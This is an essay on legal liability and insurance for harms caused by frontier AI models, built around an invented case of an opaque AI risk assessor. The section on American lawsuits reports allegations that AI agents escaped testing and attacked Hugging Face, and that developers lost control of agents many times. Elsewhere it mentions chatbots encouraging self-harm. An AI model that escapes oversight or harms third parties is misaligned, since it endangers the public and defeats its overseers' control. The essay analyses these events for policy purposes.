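In the last case, the developer would save money by buying the check only if courts blamed it after more than 62.5% of incidents.

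Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases the model. Suppose it expects to earn $120 million before paying for the check or for any harm. Under an accurate negligence rule, it buys the check, releases the model and keeps $20 million, while the public bears $40 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for that harm, so it would expect to lose $20 million and would not release the model. That is a good result if nobody else would benefit from the model, but a bad one if other people would gain a great deal.

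In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a test that suits cases where courts cannot do these sums. The court asks which party was best placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them and to act on that comparison, and that party bears the loss. The court does not have to decide whether the $100 million check was worth buying, because a developer that expects to bear the loss has good reason to work that out beforehand.

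The developer can be best placed even though it does not understand the risk either, because the test compares it with the other parties. A hospital that the model disabled could not have ordered the check, postponed the release or restricted who used the model, and it did not choose an assessor whose analysis nobody can follow. The result could differ if the hospital had ignored a security update for a year, or if the regulator had forced the developer to use that assessor.

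### Who should bear the cost of progress?

The legal philosopher Gregory Keating argues that strict liability is fair. He supports *enterprise liability*, the principle that a business should bear the typical costs of the risks it creates for gain. Even a careful business injures some people, and under negligence law they bear the whole loss while the business and its customers keep the benefits. Keating thinks it is fairer for the business to pay and to spread the cost among everyone who benefits, through prices and insurance. If the new model had 100 million paying customers, $2 a year from each would cover the expected harm of $200 million.

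On this view, a business is responsible for accidents that are characteristic of what it does, even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship at night turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock, which let in water and damaged the ship and the dock. Nobody could have foreseen exactly that, but the court made the government pay because harm from sailors' behaviour around the ship was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew there. A cyberattack by a model that can carry out cyberattacks is at least as characteristic a risk of developing such models.

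Ramakrishnan replies that both the law and ordinary morality are divided over when fairness favours strict liability. He also thinks that where the risks are enormous, preventing harm and preserving benefits may matter more than fairness between the two sides of a lawsuit. Keating's argument is also weaker for losses that businesses cannot spread in practice. A single $200 billion loss is much harder to build into prices than regular small ones.

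Accountability in Bovens's sense also includes explaining and justifying one's conduct, so payment is only part of it. A developer under strict liability could pay the victims and never say why it released the model. A negligence trial would make the developer hand over records and let lawyers question its staff. Legislators who chose strict liability would therefore need some other way to get an explanation, such as a public inquiry.

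### Reservoirs, dynamite and AI models

Judges in some cases impose strict liability without any new statute. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), mill owners in Lancashire hired contractors to build a reservoir. Water burst through old mine shafts underneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The owners did not know about the shafts and had not been careless themselves, but they had to pay. Justice Blackburn had said in the court below that people who bring something onto their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes must keep it in at their peril.

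The owners' ignorance was no excuse, but English courts have since limited the rule. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a tannery did not have to pay for solvent that had seeped into a water company's borehole, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage at the time. The developer in the invented case would struggle to rely on this limit, because its own assessor had estimated the probability of a serious incident.

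American courts developed a broader rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of American case law, lists six factors for judges to consider:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm would probably be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
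- how uncommon the activity is
- whether it is unsuitable for the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The second factor clearly counts against the developer, and so does the third, because the check leaves a risk of 1 in 5,000. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident may not seem high, and location hardly matters for software. Under the third *Restatement*, the activity must only create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and not be in common use. As Ramakrishnan points out, the second requirement will become harder to meet as more companies build powerful models.

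Judges still have to consider some of the evidence under this rule, because they need some idea of how dangerous the activity is. But they judge the activity as a whole, so a rough figure may be sufficient. The 1% bound from the clean records, combined with a possible loss of $200 billion, would probably be enough.

A greater obstacle is that courts usually apply strict liability to the company that sets off dynamite, not the one that sold it. They have treated guns the same way, reasoning that the danger comes from misuse rather than the sale. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download resembles the seller, while one that runs the model on its own computers and can stop it at any moment is more like the company doing the blasting.

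In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical company strictly liable after its product leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that negligence law was adequate because care could have prevented the leak. His reasoning supports the argument for strict liability when people are injured by a model that a developer approved on opaque evidence, where negligence law may not be adequate.

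### Exploding bottles and defective products

Product liability grew out of a different problem, that customers rarely know what went wrong in the factory. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The California Supreme Court let the jury infer that the bottler had been careless, since bottles do not usually explode if the bottler takes care. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win, but he wanted manufacturers to pay for injuries from defective products whether or not they had been careless. He argued that manufacturers could anticipate some dangers and guard against others recurring, and that they could insure themselves and spread the cost among their customers. He added that an injured person "can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process". California adopted his rule in 1963, and most other states followed.

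Traynor's last reason assumes that the manufacturer understands its product. In the invented case, neither side can explain the assessor's mistake, so the argument has to depend on his other reasons.

Although lawyers call product liability strict, the injured person must still prove a defect. This is easiest when the product departs from the maker's own specification, as a cracked bottle does. If every copy is the same, the injured person usually has to show that the design was defective, and many states require her to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Liability for failing to warn is also usually limited to risks that the maker could have known about. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) therefore describes product liability as a mixture of strict rules and rules that resemble negligence.

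An alternative design would be hard to identify for a model whose behaviour nobody can explain. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) makes this point by citing Amodei's 2025 statement that when a generative AI system does something, its makers have no precise idea why. The $100 million check is a procedure, not an alternative design, and product law mainly concerns the finished product.

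Some states make this easier for injured people. In California, once someone shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer would then have to defend an estimate that it could not explain.

### Weil and his critics

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the fullest case for strict liability for AI developers. He proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity and take a broad view of which harms are foreseeable. He also proposed insurance requirements and a new kind of punitive damages for harms too large for any company to pay for.

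Van der Merwe and colleagues, who cited his paper in their article that May, thought tort law should mainly support regulation. They expected judges to be reluctant to add AI to the short list of abnormally dangerous activities. They also worried that strict liability would discourage useful work. A developer collects only part of the benefit from its models, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may hold back a model that would do more good than harm.

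Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answered that the government can reward those wider benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. He also argued that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they do not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. It also encourages developers to look for new safety measures, whereas negligence law requires only established ones. This incentive matters if people do not yet have good ways to check an AI assessor's work.

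In his later article, Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change what a developer lets its model do. Suppose a user asks for code that he will probably use innocently but could use to hurt someone. A developer that must pay for any harm has a strong reason to make the model refuse, however large its grant. Ramakrishnan also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one student learns to break into computers and steals someone's cryptocurrency. He thinks almost no court would make the developer pay just because it had released the model.

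Legislators could limit strict liability to especially dangerous abilities, but someone would have to decide which abilities those are. A model that can attack a power grid on its own would surely qualify, but a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code is a less clear case. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would end up weighing risks against benefits, as they do in negligence cases.

These objections are strongest when a person misuses a model and much weaker when the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully written strict liability rule for such malfunctions would avoid most of the objections. He prefers to keep the claim within negligence law and let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction, as the jury did from the exploding bottle. In a stronger version of his proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

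The weaker version might not help in the invented case. Ramakrishnan reasons that a clear malfunction suggests the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and went ahead. But an assessor that reasons in ways nobody understands could miss a danger that no known precaution would reveal. Under the stronger version, the developer would have to persuade a jury that it was right to rely on an analysis it could not explain. It would often fail, so the result would be close to strict liability.

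Van der Merwe and colleagues also concede that strict liability may be especially valuable where carelessness is hard for courts to judge or hard to prove. They add that negligence law can discourage a company from investigating its own risks, because people might later use the records to sue it. Strict liability reduces this problem, since the company has to pay regardless of what its records show.

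They also point out that even strict liability affects a developer's decisions only through what the developer believes about the risk. Suppose a further safeguard costs $150 million and halves the risk. If the developer believes the risk is 1 in 1,000, it expects the safeguard to save $100 million in liability and does not add it. If the true risk is 1 in 100, the expected saving is actually $1 billion. When several developers are deciding whether to release similar models, the one whose assessor has underestimated the risk the most may well release first. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore want regulators to require certain precautions from every developer, whatever it believes about the risk of its own model.

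### American lawsuits and bills

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told some users how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. In court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". If judges agree, product liability will not apply. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot made by Character Technologies as a product, because the claims concerned particular design features. The company later settled. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product.

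These cases concern conversations that anyone can read, so a jury does not need to understand how ChatGPT works to see that it should not have encouraged a suicide. A California law also bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

Product liability would probably not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing its models and had not sold them to anyone. California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, instead relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean air or a clear road. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices.

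The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them without safeguards in an environment with flaws they could exploit, and missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state asks the court to order changes and impose penalties, but does not seek compensation for Hugging Face.

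The state alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack and misled the public about its precautions. People can judge both allegations from ordinary records, so the suit will not show whether a developer must pay for a danger that nobody could have understood. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* made a similar argument about their radios and lost.

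The Trump administration also favours liability over new safety rules. But there are few precedents on who must pay when an AI agent causes harm or how careful its developer must be, as Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil considers existing law inadequate.

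Members of Congress have proposed several changes, none of which is law. A Senate draft in September would have given AI companies a duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A court applying that duty would still have to decide what care required. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

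The draft SAFE AI Act, published in early December, would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). That description does not mention carelessness. If the final text doesn't either, the developer in the invented case would have to pay for any attack on hospitals that the new model made on its own initiative. It might not have to pay if a criminal had told the model to attack them, because somebody would then have intended the attack. Ramakrishnan's objections to strict liability become strong in roughly this kind of case. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

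### The European Union's new directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether software is one. Manufacturers must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

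Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, including death, injury, damage to their property and the loss of personal data. After an attack on a hospital, an injured patient could sue, but the hospital could not recover its lost income. A large part of the $200 billion might therefore fall outside the directive.

The patient would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect injured her, but the directive gives her considerable help. If she has a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and present it in a form that is easy to understand. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. There is a further presumption for technically complex cases, which has two conditions:

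1. Proving the defect, or its link to the injury, is excessively difficult for her even after disclosure, for example because she would have to explain how an AI system works internally.
2. She shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The court must then presume whichever of these she could not prove, and the developer may try to rebut the presumption. The assessor's analysis would help the developer very little, because the developer could not explain to the court why the analysis was right. Up to this point, the directive puts a company that relied on opaque evidence at a disadvantage.

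But the developer also has the development risk defence. It does not have to pay if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. In 1997 the European Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in an earlier directive and held that the test is objective and depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the manufacturer or its industry actually knew.

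If the check would have revealed four-fifths of the dangerous flaws, the defence would not cover those, because people could have discovered them. Without the check, the developer would expect to owe

4/5 × $200 million = $160 million

so it would still save money by buying the check for $100 million. But it would owe nothing for the remaining fifth of incidents, those caused by flaws that nobody could have discovered. Those are the incidents for which a developer is least to blame, and strict liability would otherwise have compensated the victims anyway.

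Courts have not decided whether an AI system's analysis counts as knowledge if no human can follow it. If it does, the developer would have to prove that no available AI system could have found the flaw, which would be very difficult. If it does not, the defence would cover more flaws as AI systems moved further ahead of human understanding. The directive lets member states exclude the defence under certain conditions, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the earlier one. Two patients injured in the same attack could therefore have different rights if different countries' laws applied to them.

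## Where does liability stop working as accountability?

Strict liability encourages a developer to prevent harm because the developer expects to pay for the harm it causes. But the developer in the invented case has $20 billion, and an incident would cause $200 billion in damage. It can't pay more than it has, so liability for the other $180 billion gives it no further reason to prevent the incident.

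### A developer with too little to lose

A company is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident that does $100,000 of damage. This person will treat that accident like one that causes $30,000 of damage, since they lose the same amount either way.

In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, which determines the probability p(x) of an accident that costs L. The best level of care for everyone is the one that minimises

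x + p(x) × L

Under strict liability, a company that cares only about its average result, and whose assets y are less than L, minimises this instead:

x + p(x) × y

The independent check costs $100 million and removes four-fifths of the risk. It is worth buying for a developer that can pay damages in full. A developer with only $20 billion to lose would not buy it, because the check would reduce its expected liability by only $16 million, from $20 million to $4 million.

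| What the developer could lose | Expected liability without the check | Expected liability with the check | Does it buy the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $4 million | No |
| $40 billion | $40 million | $8 million | No |
| $125 billion | $125 million | $25 million | Breaks even |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $40 million | Yes |

The developer also becomes too willing to release the model. If it expects to earn $120 million, it keeps $100 million on average after paying what it can, while other people bear $180 million of expected harm without compensation. If it had to pay in full, it would not release the model.

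Shavell found that the problem is smaller under negligence law, because a careful company escapes liability. The developer would then buy the check if it had more than $100 billion to lose, compared with $125 billion under strict liability. But negligence law has this advantage only if courts can tell who was careful, which is hard when the evidence is opaque.

Some real developers have much more to lose. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's filing to go public. That would be just enough to justify paying for the check. But Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with injured people for the money.

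### Requiring assets or insurance

A government could allow only companies with at least $200 billion in assets to release such models. Shavell objects that asset requirements exclude companies that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst they might cause. The developer in the invented case is one such company. The requirement would also leave the market to a few very large companies.

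The law could instead make a company's owners pay. Shavell thinks this helps if the owners have money at stake and can control what the company does. A parent company might meet both conditions, but someone with a few shares in a pension plan can't control the company.

Another remedy is compulsory insurance. A nearly judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. In this example, nine-tenths of its premium would cover losses it would never bear. If the law required a $200 billion policy, a fair premium would be $200 million without the check and $40 million with it. Spending $100 million on the check would then save the developer $160 million in premiums.

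That works only if the insurer can observe how careful the developer is. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, and in Shavell's model a fully insured company then takes no care at all. Suppose a different precaution cost $10 million and reduced the risk just as much as the check. An uninsured developer would buy it to protect its $20 billion, but a fully insured one would buy it only if the insurer could see it and reduce the premium. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) confirms that compulsory insurance can weaken incentives in this way.

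### What insurers will cover

Most insurers are trying to cover less AI risk. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions that year. One proposed exclusion, from W.R. Berkley, applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers, such as AIG, obtained the option to exclude AI-related damage but did not yet plan to use it. In November, Lucas reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) that exclusions were still spreading and that most businesses had not checked their policies.

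A few specialists sell AI insurance, but CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage, though the news site Semafor noted the figure was disputed. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

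Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance would reduce harm. Insurance can make companies careless because someone else will pay for the harm they cause (moral hazard). But insurers can also inspect the companies they insure, refuse to cover dangerous practices and charge safer companies less. Trout thinks these efforts could do the most good against rare catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers who are not at risk put little pressure on a company to be safe, and founders tend to be overconfident about disasters that have never happened.

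Trout recommends requiring frontier developers to insure only against catastrophes, through a specialised insurer that they would ideally own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own subsidiary to insure itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a stake in the subject, although he says the company did not fund the research.

Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. Even if the developer added that much to its own $20 billion, the check would save it only $32 million. He accepts that insurers would do little about judgment-proofness among the largest developers, and expects more benefit from restraining races for market share. For larger disasters, he suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums based on risk. A public official would then have to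 estimate the risk, and could not follow the assessor's analysis either.

### Can an insurer price a risk it doesn't understand?

Insurers can set premiums without knowing what causes losses if they have records of enough losses. Many people died each year, so life insurers could set premiums from records of deaths long before doctors could explain most of them. The insurer in the invented case has 300 systems and no serious incidents to work from.

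An insurer could still set a premium. A fair premium equals the expected loss, so a $200 billion policy would cost $200 million based on the assessor's figure. A cautious insurer that relied only on the 300 records might charge about $660 million, or even $2 billion.

CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental reason that AI is hard to insure, since companies know much more than their insurers about how they use it. Its proposal to license independent organisations to verify companies' practices could correct this. But when the evidence is opaque, neither the developer nor the insurer understands it, so the developer has nothing to disclose that would help.

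An insurer would still have more reason than the developer's board to look for evidence that people can check, because it earns nothing from the model's success and would lose its own money if the model caused an incident. But competition can weaken this incentive. If several insurers each rely on an AI assessor, the one whose assessor most underestimates the risk will offer the lowest premium and win the business. An insurer that sold a $200 billion policy with only $20 billion of capital would also be judgment-proof.

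Insurers can refuse cover, and Anthropic has warned that a catastrophic incident might exceed their capacity and expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). If cover were compulsory, a refusal would keep the model off the market. That would leave the decision to an unelected private company that needs to consider only its own losses.

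### The nuclear model

The United States has used shared insurance for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The fund pays on behalf of whoever is liable for an accident, including suppliers, so injured people do not have to find out which contractor can afford to compensate them. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes where the money comes from:

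- The plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
- If the damage exceeds that, owners pay up to about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, or about $15 billion in total.
- If that is not enough, they pay a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

This adds up to a little over $16 billion. If damages exceed that amount, Congress must consider whether to provide more. The largest test so far was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

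A similar fund for AI would make each developer partly responsible for its competitors' accidents. The companies best able to examine a new model would then have a financial reason to do so, although they might all trust the same assessor. There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each would owe a larger share. If ten developers split the $180 billion that the developer in the invented case could not pay, each would owe $18 billion.

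Capping liability at $16 billion also weakens a rich developer's incentives, leaving them the same as those of a developer that owns only $16 billion. The rich developer would not buy the check, because it would save only $12.8 million by doing so. In the nuclear industry, inspectors partly make up for the weaker incentives. CSIS points out that a single agency monitors roughly 100 reactors at known sites, whereas copies of an AI model can run almost anywhere.

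### Paying for near misses

Weil's punitive damages would make developers pay before a catastrophe, while they still have money. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he explains that some harms are too large for any company or insurer to pay for. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, he wants the court to add damages for the larger risk. In simplified form, the amount is

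punitive damages per case = (probability of catastrophe × harm nobody could pay for) ÷ expected number of smaller cases

Suppose the new model has a 1 in 50 chance of a near miss in its first year, such as an attack that shuts one hospital for an hour and costs $5 million. It also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $200 billion incident, of which $180 billion would go unpaid. The punitive damages for a near miss would be

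(1/1,000 × $180 billion) ÷ 1/50 = $9 billion

The developer could pay that. Before releasing the model, it would expect to pay $180 million in punitive damages and $20 million for the catastrophe, a total equal to the expected harm of $200 million. If the check made both kinds of incident 80% less likely, the developer would buy it.

Weil would also raise the damages where preventing the smaller harm would help prevent the larger one. Otherwise, a developer might spend heavily to prevent minor accidents and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged.

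The proposal depends on near misses being fairly common. If their probability were below about 1 in 110, the damages would exceed the developer's $20 billion, and if the first failure were the catastrophe, there would be no earlier case in which to award them. The proposal would also require a large change in the law. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be valid, but the proposed award would be 1,800 times the compensation.

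Jurors would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts on each side would disagree. Weil replies that the estimates can be rough as long as they are not biased in one direction. But if jurors used the 1% bound, the formula would give $90 billion, and the developer could still pay only $20 billion. The developer would pay too little when jurors guessed low and could not make up the difference when they guessed high, so even unbiased errors may leave it paying too little on average.

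### Paying and answering

People harmed by an AI model might still want to know why the company released it, even if they were fully compensated. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid the families, but the public got its main explanation from a presidential commission led by John Kemeny. In 1994 Charles Vincent and colleagues published a survey of 227 patients and relatives taking legal action over medical injuries in Britain. Besides compensation, the respondents wanted an explanation, someone held to account, and changes that would protect other patients.

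A lawsuit can produce an explanation, but the parties can also settle before anyone testifies and agree to keep the documents secret. An insurer that wants to limit its costs may prefer this. The directors might then not have to explain why they trusted the assessor.

Payment can also seem to buy permission. The legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something allowed, from a sanction for doing something forbidden. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that more parents collected their children late after Israeli day-care centres began to fine them for it, perhaps because they now felt entitled to. The possibility of losing $20 billion is a much stronger deterrent than a small fine, but a fully insured developer could come to treat the danger to other people as an annual premium in its budget.

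Even under strict liability, whoever sues also has to prove which model caused the harm. If agents from five developers reacted to one another and crashed a payment system, there might be no way to tell whose agent was responsible. Trout expects developers to escape liability for many harms of this kind unless the law changes. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let women injured by the drug DES seek damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares, because the women could not identify whose pills their mothers had taken. But the makers had sold essentially the same drug, while AI models can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

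After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no working courts or no survivors to bring a claim. Weil wants punitive damages to cover such harms in advance, including human extinction. In an interview with AXRP, he imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 8,100 deaths. At $10 million per life, a figure that American regulators use, the expected harm is $81 billion. Even if a near miss were certain, the damages would have to be that high, and most developers would again be unable to pay.

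### Making developers pay for understanding

Defenders of liability can reply that it gives developers a reason to produce evidence that people understand. If a developer thought a model was too risky given current knowledge, Weil would want the developer to wait for better tools. Insurers could reward clearer evidence too. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes the theory that insurers will charge less for systems whose makers are open about data and training.

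In the invented case, a cautious insurer would charge $660 million if it had only the 300 records. If the developer could make the analysis clear enough for the insurer to confirm the assessor's figure, the premium would fall to $200 million. The developer would save money by doing this for anything less than $460 million. If it had no insurance and only $20 billion to lose, the same change would reduce its expected liability by about $46 million, giving it a tenth of the incentive. However, no amount of money will help if the analysis uses concepts that people cannot learn before the board votes.

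Liability can also make companies hide what they know. Trout cites critics who found that some insurers had encouraged customers to conceal information or tick boxes to avoid being sued. Like van der Merwe and colleagues, he thinks liability without fault reduces this problem.

The law can require disclosure more directly, but the information may not be what injured people need. When Anthropic filed to sell shares, it had to warn investors about risks to their money, and those warnings took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The warnings covered AI systems that take harmful actions without human intervention. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and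 wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus.

Compensation still matters to whether an approval is legitimate. People who live near a hospital that the new model might disable have a strong objection to a permit that leaves $180 billion of losses with the public. If the regulator issued a permit only after the developer had secured the full $200 billion, those residents would have one less reason to reject it. But they could still object that nobody had the authority to expose them to the danger, or that the regulator could not explain why it thought the model was safe. A larger fund would not resolve either objection or bring back a patient who died in the attack.

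## What procedures could make such an approval accountable?

A regulator that cannot explain an estimate can still state which parts of the case it understands, which parts it takes on trust, and whether the permit would make sense if that trust were mistaken. Barrett and colleagues have developed a method for this, using two documents that Bloomfield proposed a few months earlier.

### Putting understanding on record

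The *Understanding Basis* explains why people understand a system well enough to make a particular decision about it. Engineers write it as an addition to the safety case. They check that the argument is consistent, that evidence supports it, that its simplifications are close enough to the truth, and that it agrees with what other fields know. They also check whether the case looks tidy only because it omits awkward facts or dissenting experts.

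The person who will make the decision then writes a *Personal Understanding Statement*, in which she claims to understand enough to decide. She has to support that claim for four things:

- the safety justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence
- the system and the surroundings in which people will use it
- the decision, including what it is for and what would follow if it were wrong
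- the choice of question, meaning why she is making this decision and not an alternative one.

A board could understand everything about releasing a model to the public and still ask the wrong question, because it never considered releasing the model to fifty hospitals instead.

For each of these, she shows that she can reason from the evidence to the claims, explain the case in her own words, predict what would happen if something changed, find weaknesses in the case, and say how to revise it. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of these abilities. In one, an expert changes a fact, such as how well a safeguard works, and she writes down her prediction before hearing the answer. In another, an expert plants errors in a document without telling her how many.

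She also marks how she understands each part. "Direct grasp" means she can reconstruct and defend it herself. "Warranted deference" means she cannot, but she knows what the part does in the case and has good grounds to trust the understanding of the people who produced it. The second label fits a statistician's calculation but not the AI assessor's analysis, because no person understands that analysis.

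Finally, she keeps a register of what she does not understand. For each entry she answers two questions: how much of this does she grasp, and does the decision depend on grasping it? If the decision does not depend on it, the gap is harmless. Otherwise she must close the gap, find good grounds to defer, or decline to decide. A director in the invented case might write these entries:

| Item | How much she grasps | Does the decision depend on it? | What should happen |
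|---|---|---|---|
| How the assessor derived 1 in 1,000 | Nothing | Yes if the model's first-year benefit is $1 billion, no if it is $3 billion | Refuse approval at $1 billion; record the gap and continue at $3 billion |
| Why 300 clean records suggest a risk below 1% | Its role in the case | Yes | Defer to a statistician, whose calculation others can repeat |
| Whether the new model resembles the 300 systems | Part of it | Yes | Postpone the vote until engineers have compared them, or release only the abilities that earlier systems had |

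She can test whether a decision depends on an item of evidence by removing it and assuming the worst that the remaining evidence allows. Without the assessor's figure, she has only the 1% bound from the clean records. That bound could justify release if the benefit is $3 billion, but not if it is $1 billion. At $1 billion she should vote against release, because she has neither an explanation of the derivation nor good grounds to defer to it.

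A director who wants the release has a reason to answer "no" in the third column. Somebody independent should therefore repeat the calculation.

### What the trials showed

In the main trial, four people spent 12 weeks playing engineers and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for the model, but it relied on Google's own oversight and concerned severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

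The team could not justify using the agent as planned, so it restricted the agent to product code, added safeguards, and changed the decision from using the agent to funding more work on the safeguards. Writing the statements also made team members admit that they did not fully understand a case they had helped to build. One member's register listed the case's target of 1 in 10,000. That member did not understand the target's derivation at all, although the decision depended on it, and the case in fact contained no derivation. Another member noticed that a good argument can produce "the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives".

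The other trial used the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligent AI. The team sketched an Understanding Basis for it but ran out of time to write a Personal Understanding Statement.

The trials suggest that people can produce these documents and that doing so can improve a decision. No one knows yet whether the method can distinguish a director who understands a case from one who does not, because the team has not given its tests to anyone. The trials also had no comparison group working with an ordinary safety case, and the method's developers took part in them.

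### Evidence that people can inspect

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, assumes that nobody fully understands a complicated system and asks how partial understanding can be accountable. He works on computer security, where attackers profit from whatever defenders have failed to understand. He sets six conditions, all of them necessary:

- Scope and assumptions: the permit says which uses it covers, and that it assumes the new model resembles the 300 systems.
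- Inspectable evidence: people can check each claim without relying on the AI system that made it.
- Responsibility: a named person or office accepts the evidence, maintains the assumptions and accepts the remaining uncertainty.
- Visible unknowns: the record says what nobody has tested or explained.
- Usefulness for action: each person gets the information her role requires, such as how to suspend the model or how to object to the permit.
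- Maintenance: a change to the model or the assessor triggers a new look at the evidence.

The regulator could meet all six conditions for a permit that relied on the clean records, but a permit that relied on the figure of 1 in 1,000 would fail the condition on evidence even if the regulator met the other five.

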